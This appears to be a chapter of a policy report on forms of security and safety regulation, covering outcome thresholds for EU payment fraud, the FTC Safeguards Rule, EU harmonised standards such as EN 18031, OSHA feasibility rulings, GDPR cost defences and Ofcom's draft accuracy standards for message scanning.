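EU law normally requires multi-factor authentication for online payments, under the name "strong customer authentication". This is a nuisance for customers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank or other payment provider can therefore skip it for payments that look low-risk, but only while its own fraud rate is within these limits:

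| Largest payment without strong authentication | Fraud limit for cards | Fraud limit for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

To calculate the rate, the provider divides the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over 90 days. It must count a fraud even if it recovers the money, and include payments that went through strong authentication. It must also screen each payment in real time for signs such as malware or an abnormal location.

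Suppose a bank handles €200 million of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €100,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, which allows it to skip strong authentication for payments of up to €250. Then criminals find a way round its screening, and fraud doubles to €200,000, or 0.1%. The bank must report this to its supervisor immediately. If the rate is still above 0.06% in the next quarter, the bank must stop using the exemption for payments above €100, and it can resume only after a quarter back within the limit.

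Nobody had to amend the regulation or even understand the new fraud for this to happen, because the fraud rate rises whatever method the criminals use. A rule that listed suspicious patterns would have needed an update. The bank also has a strong reason to find out what went wrong, and much better data than its supervisor.

Supervisors mostly check calculations. Auditors must examine the provider's method and reported rates every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the provider using the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, so a customer's bank doesn't have to know the rate of the shop's payment company.

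The weak point is how the outcome is defined. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), written about the draft rules, points out that the rate measures the value of fraud, so a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify. In the example above, the 0.13% limit allows €260,000 of fraud per quarter, which could mean 26,000 customers losing €10 each.

Scams that trick customers into approving a payment create another difficulty. According to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, the new EU payment regulation will treat such payments as unauthorised and make providers refund them in full. If the fraud rate is calculated using that definition, some providers could exceed their limit without any increase in crime.

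The new regulation has not yet replaced these limits. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the agreed package on 22 April 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it in May. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, write that the agreed text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemption for low-risk payments.

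New technical standards covering the exemptions are due 12 months after the regulation enters into force. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected publication in the second half of 2026 and compliance in the first half of 2028. In the meantime, the limits from 2018 apply and have not changed, although the Commission's regulation required EBA to review them by March 2021.

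Outcome thresholds work for payments because fraud is frequent and fairly easy to count, but they are much less useful for rare disasters. A tester who sees no failures needs about 3,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A large bank processes that many payments in minutes, but the evidence on reactor accidents would arrive far too late.

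### A process duty: the Safeguards Rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a Safeguards Rule for financial companies outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The first version, from 2002, required a written security programme but left most of its content to the company. The FTC made it much more specific in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The current text, in eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, requires a company to:

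- write a risk assessment that includes criteria for judging threats and explains how the company will reduce or accept each risk;
- hire or assign someone to attempt a break-in (a penetration test) every year and scan for known vulnerabilities at least every six months, unless it monitors its systems continuously;
- report to its board in writing at least once a year;
- notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach that affects at least 500 consumers.

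Companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from several of these duties, including the written assessment and the testing schedule. The rule also requires specific controls. Companies must encrypt customer data and use multi-factor authentication, but the person in charge of security can approve alternatives. An alternative to encryption is allowed only if encryption is infeasible.

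An inspector asks for the documents and checks their dates. A missing penetration test is easy to prove, and the same schedule works for companies with very different computer systems. But a company's documents can be in order even when its security is poor. Its own risk assessment determines what the yearly test covers, so it can leave out an old server that staff consider risky, and hire a tester who seldom finds anything.

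The rule also sets no deadline for repairs. A company must adjust its programme in light of the test results, and its incident plan must cover fixing weaknesses, but it could find the same weakness in January and July and argue that the repair was still on schedule. Without a deadline, a testing duty mainly proves that the company knew about its problems. Regulators can set one. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already exploiting, with a default deadline of two weeks for recent flaws.

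There is some evidence that process duties work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, even though the laws generally did not require them to carry out their plans. However, a company planning its security gets much less feedback than a factory, which can measure the chemicals it saves.

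### An order that was too vague to enforce

The FTC's case against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, shows why dates and documents matter. In 2005 a LabMD billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed the data of 9,300 consumers, including social security numbers and medical information, according to National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down*. In 2016 the FTC ruled that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice and ordered the company to set up a comprehensive programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

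A federal appeals court threw out the order in June 2018. Writing for the court in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but objected to the remedy. The order required the company to rebuild its security to meet what he called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", and did not prohibit any specific practice.

If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, the agency would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation, as Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explains. The FTC's expert might testify that a reasonable programme includes a certain measure, and LabMD's expert might disagree. Nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. If the judge sided with the FTC, LabMD would face punishment for missing a requirement that nobody had written down beforehand.

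The ruling concerned an order against one company and did not bar legislators from using words like "reasonable". It is also compatible with the German court's acceptance of open wording in Kalkar, since a statute can use such wording if an authority specifies what it requires before punishing anyone. The FTC responded to the ruling by making its new data security orders more specific, as its consumer protection director announced in January 2020. A requirement to scan systems every six months may be crude, but a judge can tell whether a company has obeyed it.

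### Designing to the test

One problem with precise duties is that companies can optimise for the measurement. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) studies this problem in American diesel regulation, which limits emissions but lets manufacturers choose the technology. This approach is called performance-based regulation, and it includes both technical and outcome thresholds. Its advantage is that companies can look for the cheapest solution. But the regulator has to measure performance, and for decades it did so mainly in laboratories, using driving cycles that every manufacturer knew in advance.

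Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models with portable measuring equipment in 2013 and found nitrogen oxide emissions of 15 to 35 times the US limit in one and 5 to 20 times in the other. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

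Engine makers had used this trick before. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over engines that passed the laboratory test but switched to a dirtier, fuel-saving mode on the highway. The problem also went beyond outright fraud. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that modern diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road.

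From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a road test in addition to the laboratory test. The road limit for nitrogen oxides was initially 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Despite the higher limit, the new rule was stricter, because a car that was clean only in the laboratory could no longer pass.

A user who adds "123!" to a word to satisfy a website does something similar on a small scale, without dishonesty. The payment rules are harder to game in this way because providers calculate the fraud rate from all their real payments and have no separate test to prepare for. Providers could still misclassify fraud, so the audits matter. Where a regulator needs a separate test, it should vary the conditions, keep some of them secret and compare the results with performance in ordinary use.

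### Matching the form to the problem

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that a regulator should generally regulate the outcome if it can measure that outcome well. If it cannot, but the companies are similar enough for the same action to suit them all, it can prescribe that action. Process duties are for cases where the outcome is hard to measure and the companies differ too much for a common solution.

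Attackers adapt, which their scheme does not emphasise. A named control or technical threshold can therefore become useless while every company still complies. An outcome threshold covers new attacks without being rewritten, but only detects them after people have been harmed. Most security duties should therefore combine several forms, as the Safeguards Rule does, with a few named controls against well-known attacks and regular testing to find new ones. Outcome limits are worth adding wherever harm is frequent enough to measure.

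| Form | When it fits | What an inspector checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named control | One measure suits nearly all companies and will stay useful for years | Whether the measure is present | Attackers use another route, or the measure goes out of date |
| Technical threshold | A property of the product is measurable and closely related to safety | A test result or setting, under stated conditions | Companies or users meet the number without the protection it stands for |
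| Outcome threshold | Harm is frequent, quick to appear and hard to hide | Audited figures from real use | The definition leaves out some harm, or the figures arrive too late |
| Process duty | Companies differ widely and outcomes are hard to measure | Dated assessments, test reports and repairs | The paperwork is complete but the security is poor |

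## Using technical standards to define product-safety duties

The EU's Machinery Directive requires guards on machines to "be located at an adequate distance from the danger zone", but an inspector cannot measure "adequate". For electric lawnmowers, a European technical standard from 2010 requires the blade to stay at least 120 mm from the rear wall of its housing. The General Court's judgment in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017) discusses both rules in a dispute over a mower where this gap was only 87 mm.

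In much of EU product law, legislators write a broad safety aim, called an essential requirement, and leave the details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk systems.

### From legal requirement to cited standard

The procedure has six steps:

1. Legislators set the essential requirement, for example that a connected device must protect its user's personal data.
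2. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical products) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The request lists the standards it wants and the deadlines. The bodies may decline.
3. Technical committees write the draft. Most of the experts work for companies. National standards bodies collect comments from the public and usually vote on the final text.
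4. The Commission assesses whether the result complies with its request, and may send comments back several times.
5. The Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This is known as citing the standard.
6. From that day, a product that meets the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that it satisfies the essential requirements that the standard covers.

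Without the fifth step, a standard may still be good engineering advice, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission sometimes refuses to cite standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Business sectors* lists some of the obstacles to citation for electromagnetic interference standards, such as performance criteria that manufacturers define themselves. The Commission's objection to those criteria makes sense because passing a test proves little if the manufacturer chose the pass mark.

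Harmonised standards are voluntary. A manufacturer can build its mower differently, but then it has to show in its technical file that the design meets the essential requirement, using other standards, national rules or its own specifications. If the gap is 87 mm, for example, it might try to prove that a brake stops the blade before a foot can reach it. The Latvian authorities in the lawnmower case thought the alternative had to be at least as safe as a design that followed the standard. The court did not rule on this, but it is a sensible target for anyone who expects an inspection. The judges acknowledged that the other ways of showing compliance are "more onerous". Under some laws, a manufacturer that departs from the standard also loses the right to assess its own product and has to pay a notified body to do it.

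### EN 18031, a standard cited with restrictions

The cybersecurity standards for radio equipment show how much the Commission can change at the fifth step. In 2021 it decided that internet-connected devices with a radio, such as phones, routers and baby monitors, would have to protect networks and personal data and guard against fraud. These requirements were due to apply from August 2024, but the Commission postponed them to 1 August 2025, largely because the standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC wrote the standards in three parts, EN 18031-1 to EN 18031-3, one for each requirement.

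The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three parts on 30 January 2025, six months before the duties began, but with these restrictions:

| What gives no presumption | Parts | Commission's reason | What the manufacturer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections called "rationale" and "guidance" | All | They contain explanations and examples, not specifications | Nothing extra |
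| A product whose user may go without a password under the default-password clauses | All | This leaves the risk of unauthorised access | Remove the option or use a notified body |
| A toy or childcare device without parental or guardian control | 2 | Some of the access controls that the standard allows may not be compatible with parental control | Add parental control or use a notified body |
| The criteria for secure updates | 3 | None of the listed methods is enough by itself to protect financial assets | Use a notified body in every case |

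The clauses on default passwords, 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, let a manufacturer give users the choice of not setting or using any password, so a router with a "skip" button on its set-up screen could have met the standard. This gap is easy to overlook, since even a ban on universal default passwords, like the British one, does not obviously cover a camera that has no password.

The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* explains that a manufacturer could assess its own product only if it applied the relevant standard and none of the restrictions affected the product. The router company could therefore solve its problem inexpensively by deleting the skip button and signing its own declaration. But if the update clause applied, a company whose device handles money had to use one of the 24 notified bodies then competent for this work, even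 if its updates combined digital signatures with access control.

Although a restriction formally only withholds the presumption of conformity, two of these restrictions added requirements in practice, because most companies would rather require a password or build in parental controls than pay for an outside assessment. The restrictions repaired the standards quickly, whereas sending all three parts back for redrafting would probably have left manufacturers with no cited standard in August 2025.

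The update restriction is less satisfactory because it establishes that each listed method is insufficient by itself but doesn't specify which combination would be enough. Notified bodies therefore have to decide, and may decide differently. Nemko (2025), a testing company, said in a webinar that uncertainty about interpreting the standards led many manufacturers to use a notified body even where they could have assessed themselves. Nemko has an interest in saying this because it sells such assessments, but the Commission also declines to advise on specific products in its guidance.

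### When the Commission changes or replaces a standard

If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard does not fully satisfy the essential requirements, it can file a formal objection. The Commission then consults national experts and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. In 2015, for example, it restricted a standard for earth-moving machinery after an objection about how well drivers could see their surroundings. Manufacturers could still sell the machines, but for certain excavators, following that part of the standard no longer gave them a presumption of conformity.

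If the standards bodies do not produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write the technical requirements itself, as "common specifications". The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, allows this when the bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline or produced a standard that does not comply with the request, and no suitable standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. A product that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements.

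Medical-device law goes further by requiring manufacturers to follow the Commission's common specifications unless they can justify a solution that is at least as safe. In 2022 the Commission adopted specifications for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and wrinkle fillers.

This power gives the Commission some leverage over standards bodies that stall. It is still best used as a last resort, because the Commission would need mostly the same experts to write a good specification, and many of them work for the same companies.

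### Whether an older standard still protects a manufacturer

When the standards bodies revise a standard, they set a date of withdrawal for the old version. Until that date, manufacturers can normally use either version. The lawnmower case tested how far this protects manufacturers who use the old one.

Global Garden Products, an Italian company, sold an electric mower called the Stiga Collector 35 EL. In September 2012 it declared that the mower complied with EU law, relying on the 2006 edition of the lawnmower standard. That edition set no precise minimum distance between the blade and the rear wall. The 2010 edition, which the Commission had cited in April 2011, required 120 mm.

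In April 2013 the Latvian consumer authority obtained some of the mowers. A Slovenian laboratory tested one against the newer edition and measured 87 mm. Latvia told the company that the 2010 edition represented the state of the art and that the older one no longer counted. The distributor withdrew the mower. In June 2015 the Commission declared Latvia's action justified, and Swedish authorities then announced that nobody could sell or use the mower.

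The Commission had cited the 2006 edition of the standard under an older machinery directive, which a new one replaced in December 2009. It argued that the old citation gave no presumption of conformity under the new directive. If so, manufacturers had no cited standard for this kind of mower for about 15 months, until April 2011.

The General Court rejected this in January 2017. The judges reasoned that a citation is a legal act, so it remains valid until the Commission openly repeals it, and that companies must be able to foresee when that will happen. According to a note in the Official Journal, the presumption for a superseded standard generally ends on the withdrawal date set by the standards body. CENELEC had set that date as 1 September 2013. The presumption therefore covered the mower until 31 August, which the company said was the last day it made the model. The court also estimated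 that the Commission's reading would have left manufacturers with about 200 fewer usable standards when the new directive took effect.

The court annulled the decision. In December 2018, the European Commission accepted in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* that Latvia's measure was not justified, more than five years after the authority obtained the mowers.

An older standard protects a manufacturer only until its withdrawal date. An identical mower placed on the market on 1 September 2013 would have had no presumption of conformity. Before that date, authorities could still have acted against the mower by proving that it failed the essential requirement itself, but they never tried to prove that 87 mm was dangerous. They showed only that it was less than 120 mm, a figure the company did not yet have to meet.

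For almost 29 months, a mower could fall short of what Latvia called the state of the art and still be presumed safe. That seems reasonable for a blade housing, since factories need time to retool and the danger doesn't change. The same period would be very long for a defence against attackers, who might learn to defeat the older version in a week. The Commission can set an earlier end date, but the court made clear that it must publish that date.

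### Private authors and public law

Private bodies write harmonised standards and nobody has to follow them, yet authorities and courts must give them legal effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this conflict in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, and they cracked. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued its supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court about the harmonised standard for such stone.

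The judges held that the standard was part of EU law once the Commission had cited it, so they could interpret it. But they held that the presumption did not bind the Irish courts when deciding whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. A company that meets a harmonised standard therefore has some protection against market regulators, but it may still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

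The Commission responded to this judgment by checking standards more closely, which also slowed their citation. If a standard is part of EU law, the Commission can hardly treat its citation as a formality. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (Dingemann and Kottmann, 2020) discusses both the ruling and the stricter checks.

The ruling also strengthened an old complaint that people had to pay to read part of the law, because the national members of CEN and CENELEC sell standards and claim copyright in them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused to release them, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

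In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that result. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards form part of EU law and people may need them to check whether a product complies. The judgment concerned requests for documents that the Commission holds. It did not order the standards bodies to put their catalogues online for free or abolish their copyright. It has still had some practical effect, as a copy of EN 18031-2 from NEK (2024), the Norwegian electrotechnical standards body, is stamped with the case number.

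Besides limited access, critics object that companies write the rules they will have to obey, while consumer groups and small firms can rarely afford to send experts to years of meetings. The companies' experts do know the products well, as TeleTrusT's vendors do. The standards bodies can also point out that national bodies consult the public and that EU law requires standards bodies to involve consumers and smaller businesses. CEN reports every year on how it meets such duties, including how it shares drafts and responds to comments, though much of its data comes from a survey of its own members (CEN, 2026).

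One can also reply that the standards are voluntary, but this is weak where the alternative is a compulsory outside assessment, as it was for EN 18031. A better reply is that the Commission has the final say. It stopped the option to go without a password after that option had passed the drafting committee, the public comments and the vote. But the Commission can only restrict the faults it notices, and several rounds of expert review had let this one through.

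ETSI already publishes its standards for free and gets most of its funding from membership fees, which suggests that standards bodies can operate without charging for access. But companies can join ETSI directly, so free access does not by itself reduce industry's influence. Since 2023, EU law has let only national standards bodies make the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission, including whether to adopt them.

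### Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in late 2026

The same method is now under strain in the much larger Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027 and will replace the cybersecurity duties for radio equipment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026) ends those duties on the same day, and the Commission plans to delete the EN 18031 citations afterwards. Companies that adapted their products to EN 18031 in 2025 will therefore have had its presumption of conformity for less than three years.

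In February 2025 the Commission asked the standards bodies for 41 standards. Fifteen are general and cover matters such as secure default settings and vulnerability handling. The other 26 cover particular products, such as password managers and smart door locks.

The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its support. More than 30 other standards are still in preparation. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* (2026) notes that the Commission had not cited any of them by November, so none gave a presumption of conformity.

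The new standard on principles may never give a presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article from a company that sells compliance software, reports that there are no plans to cite it. Among the general standards, only the one on handling vulnerabilities is currently expected to appear in the Official Journal, and it is still a draft. A manufacturer follows the principles by assessing its risks and choosing measures to match. This is a process duty, so it gives inspectors no figure comparable to 120 mm to check.

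The product standards should be more specific. ETSI opened the approval procedure for 17 of them in August 2026, and the drafts are public (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The Commission has been involved before the final vote. Minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) record that some drafts had reached a second or third assessment by June. These early comments take time, but they should reduce the need for restrictions like those on EN 18031.

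IBF Solutions reports that a decision of 10 November extended the deadline for product standards by three months, from the end of October 2026 to the end of January 2027. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) had proposed a two-month extension in July because of "procedural and technical complexities", but the Commission did not adopt that version.

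The general standards on technical measures, such as access control and secure updates, are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies. The Commission must then assess and cite them. EN 18031 took about five months from publication to citation. At that speed, the presumption of conformity would take effect in the spring of 2028, after companies had to start complying.

Makers of ordinary products can assess themselves even without a cited standard, but with less certainty about the result. Makers of many products the Act classes as "important", including browsers and routers, can normally assess themselves only if they apply a cited standard, common specifications or an approved certification scheme. Otherwise they need a notified body. Participants at the June meeting warned that competition for these bodies could intensify. The Commission was also preparing a second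 request, for products outside the listed categories.

### Recognised standards in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) selects from existing standards for medical devices, many of them international, rather than commissioning new ones. It puts the suitable ones on a public list of more than a thousand, which includes the risk-management standard ISO 14971. It can recognise only part of a standard and give its reasons, much as the Commission does with restrictions.

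A manufacturer applying to sell a device can declare that the device meets a recognised standard, which usually lets it submit less test data. But the declaration supports only the part of the application that the standard covers. FDA staff still review the application before the device goes on sale, and they can reject the declaration if the data do not support it or the standard does not fit the device.

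The FDA can recognise a good standard as soon as one exists, without waiting for a European committee to write one, but it has less influence over what the standard contains. A gap in a recognised standard is less dangerous when an official will review the device anyway. For most connected devices in the EU, no authority checks the product before it goes on sale. If the Commission had missed the password clauses in EN 18031, manufacturers could have sold devices that let users skip setting a password, based only on their own declarations.

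## Deciding what is technically feasible and what cost can excuse

A company accused of neglecting a duty often replies that the measure was "not feasible". The company may mean that nobody knows how to carry out the measure, that companies of its kind cannot obtain it, or that it costs more than it is worth. These claims need different evidence, and different people have to prove them.

| Question | Usual test | Who normally has to prove it |
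|---|---|---|
| Does the technology exist? | Someone already uses it, or engineers can probably have it ready by the deadline | The regulator, when it makes the rule |
| Can this type of company obtain it? | A typical company can install it, and the industry can bear the expense | The regulator for the industry, a company for its own exceptional situation |
| Is it worth its cost here? | Depends on the statute: some weigh cost against risk, others leave no room for the argument | The company, where the law lets it weigh cost |

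American courts have worked out the tests for existence and availability in the most detail, in disputes about poisonous dust.

### Lead in factory air

In 1978 the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit on lead in factory air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The statute required it to protect workers "to the extent feasible" but did not define the phrase. The lead industry argued that OSHA had to prove that every workplace could comply. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980) and set out what each side has to prove.

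OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical company can meet the limit in most of its operations. It can point to equipment already in use, or to an idea that engineers can probably refine and distribute before the deadline. It may demand what "only the most technologically advanced plants" have achieved, even if those plants achieved it only in some operations and some of the time. It may also set a limit that no plant has met, which lawyers call technology-forcing, if it has substantial evidence that companies making a vigorous effort can develop the technology.

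Lead smelters were the hardest case. They use sintering machines, which heat ore to drive off sulphur. OSHA's consultants found no sintering operation with less than 1,000 micrograms of lead in the air, and one plant had 14,000. The consultants did not think even 100 was achievable there. OSHA relied instead on Melvin First of Harvard, who testified that employers could make almost any lead operation safe by enclosing the machines and extracting the air. Much of the industry had never tried such basic controls. OSHA also cited a new wet process for recovering lead, which existed only in the laboratory but could reach a pilot plant in three to four years.

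The court accepted this evidence for the smelters, largely because OSHA had given them ten years to reach the new limit. The same evidence would probably not have supported a one-year deadline. A regulator therefore has to set the deadline for a measure before it can decide whether the measure is feasible.

OSHA must produce a reasonable cost estimate and show that the expense probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if a few weak companies fail. For the many industries with little lead in the air, OSHA estimated yearly costs of $84.5 million, or $134 per exposed worker, and said that nobody had offered evidence that they couldn't afford it. For the major industries, it corrected its consultants' figures, for instance by removing the cost of bringing companies into compliance with the old limit. The court allows such corrections if the agency explains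 them.

OSHA does not have to show that a standard's benefits exceed its costs. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in a 1981 case about cotton dust, because Congress had already put workers' health first, within the limits of feasibility. Under this statute, an employer can still argue that a control would ruin its industry.

Once OSHA has made its case, the burden of proof moves to the employer. A company can ask for extra time, generally a year and at most about three. If OSHA later accuses the company of a violation, the company can try to prove that the limit is impossible for a particular operation, or even for the whole industry. If it succeeds, it must still install the controls that do work and give its workers respirators to make up the difference. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) later amended the rule's compliance clause to match the judgment.

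Companies sometimes win. The court sent OSHA's findings for some other industries back for more work, and six of those industries were still contesting the new findings before the D.C. Circuit (1991) eleven years later. OSHRC's *Smith Steel Casting Company* describes a separate case in which an appeals court set aside an order to install controls because there was too little evidence that they were economically feasible.

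This is a good model for other regulators, but the court accepted OSHA's uncertain predictions partly because respirators would protect workers if the predictions turned out wrong. New security technology may have no obvious backup of that kind, so a regulator that forces its development should also say what a company must do if the technology doesn't arrive.

### Cost under the GDPR

Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR let a company weigh cost. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines on Article 25 that cost includes staff time as well as money. Under the guidelines, a company need not spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective, but being unable to pay does not excuse a violation. A company that cannot afford to process data lawfully has to process less data or none.

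The company also has to justify its choice. In 2023, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU Court of Justice ruled that an organisation sued for damages must prove its security was appropriate.

In *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*, Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021) tried to quantify the comparison between cost and risk. They priced state-of-the-art measures for three tasks: keeping email confidential, making sure staff know the rules, and controlling physical access to data. They then checked the prices in interviews with 27 organisations. They used average fines and compensation awards to measure the risk.

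| | 10 employees | 250 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of measures, low-risk data | €2,000 | €25,000 | €500,000 |
| Yearly cost of measures, high-risk data | €78,400–201,000 | €461,000–463,000 | €2.58 million |
| Average fine | €5,600 | €77,000 | €9 million |
| Expected fines per year | Under 1 cent | Under €1 | About €7,500 |
| Expected yearly loss if one company in four has a violation each year | €2,230 | €20,000 | €2.25 million |

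A company that compared its costs only with its expected fines would do almost nothing. Selzer and colleagues stress that the GDPR does not allow that calculation, because the risk in Article 32 is the risk to the people whose data the company holds. They therefore added the last row, which assumes that every violation causes harm equal to an average fine plus an average award with legal costs. On that assumption, large companies come close to balancing their costs against the harm, while small ones still seem to overspend.

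The last row is still a poor measure of harm. Fines depend partly on a company's turnover, so leaking the same medical record looks more harmful if the company is large. None of the 13 compensation rulings in the sample concerned Article 32 specifically, and the courts awarded nothing in eight of them.

The cost figures are more useful, especially when broken down by measure. For the ten-person company, almost all of the top estimate of €201,000 a year is for staff to register visitors at the gate (€73,800 for days and €122,000 for nights). Email encryption costs the same company about €4,400 at the start and €208 a year. A village clinic could reasonably refuse to hire a night guard and lock its records away instead, but it could not reasonably cite cost as an excuse for sending test results unencrypted. An authority should therefore examine a cost defence one measure at a time and ask which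 cheaper alternative the company chose.

British safety law gives cost less weight. Employers must reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the same test into the AI Act's rules on residual risk in high-risk systems. The test is workable, but the Act does not state it. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost, so a court may disagree with a provider who relies on Teichmann's reading.

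### Feasibility with the systems a company already has

The GDPR's rule on moving data directly between companies uses feasibility in a much weaker sense than American workplace law does. The EDPB's predecessor explained in 2017 that a transfer under Article 20(2) is feasible when the two systems can communicate securely and the receiving system can take the data. A company that refuses must explain the technical obstacle to the customer.

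However, a recital says that companies have no obligation to adopt or maintain compatible systems. Two music services that store playlists in incompatible formats can therefore keep those formats for years and truthfully call a direct transfer infeasible. Under OSHA's approach, a regulator would have asked whether the industry could build a common format by a certain date. Legislators who want progress should write the deadline into the duty, because companies can otherwise avoid a duty that applies only "where technically feasible" by leaving their systems as they are.

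### Scanning private messages in the UK

A long British dispute involves the same ambiguity. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can issue a "technology notice" that orders a service to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. On services with end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the software would probably have to check pictures on the user's phone before the app encrypts them. This is known as client-side scanning.

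In September 2023, shortly before the Act passed, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require such software only if it was technically feasible and met minimum standards of accuracy. If suitable technology did not exist, Ofcom could not require it. Campaigners have held the government to this condition. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) describes the accredited technology as something the government "has admitted does not yet exist".

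The technology did exist in a narrow sense. Apple announced a client-side scanning system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). But nobody had shown a system that was accurate enough and left the security of encrypted messaging intact. The government also kept a power to force companies to seek new technology. Instead of requiring accredited software, a notice can order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or source something that meets the accuracy standards.

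Those standards took three more years. The draft in Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026) (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse) works like an exam. A developer answers questions about its product, and Ofcom or an appointed assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, or 0. The product needs:

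- at least 80% of the points for performance measurement;
- at least 40% for every other objective, such as the quality of the test data or resistance to attacks;
- at least 60% for each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability;
- at least 60% overall, with a weight of 10% for maintainability and 30% for each of the others.

The overall requirement adds nothing, because a product that scores at least 60% on every principle must have a weighted average of at least 60%. More seriously, the draft requires developers to measure false positives (innocent material that the software flags) and show that the results make the product suitable for its intended use, but it sets no maximum error rate.

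Suppose a service checks a billion pictures a day, of which one in a million is illegal. A tool that finds 90% of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others would produce 900 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, so more than 99% of the alarms would concern innocent people. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens next, for example whether a person reviews each alarm before anyone calls the police. A single error limit for every service would be crude, but a regulator could at least require developers to publish the expected number of false alarms at a stated scale.

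Accreditation leaves the other questions open. Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) explains that the regulator will accredit individual products. The software company Cyacomb had suggested it might accredit hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal pictures, as a general method. Ofcom will consider the risks to encryption only when it decides whether a notice to a particular service is necessary and proportionate, and it may also commission a compatibility test then. This order is sensible, but it means a developer could win accreditation for a tool that no encrypted service can safely use.

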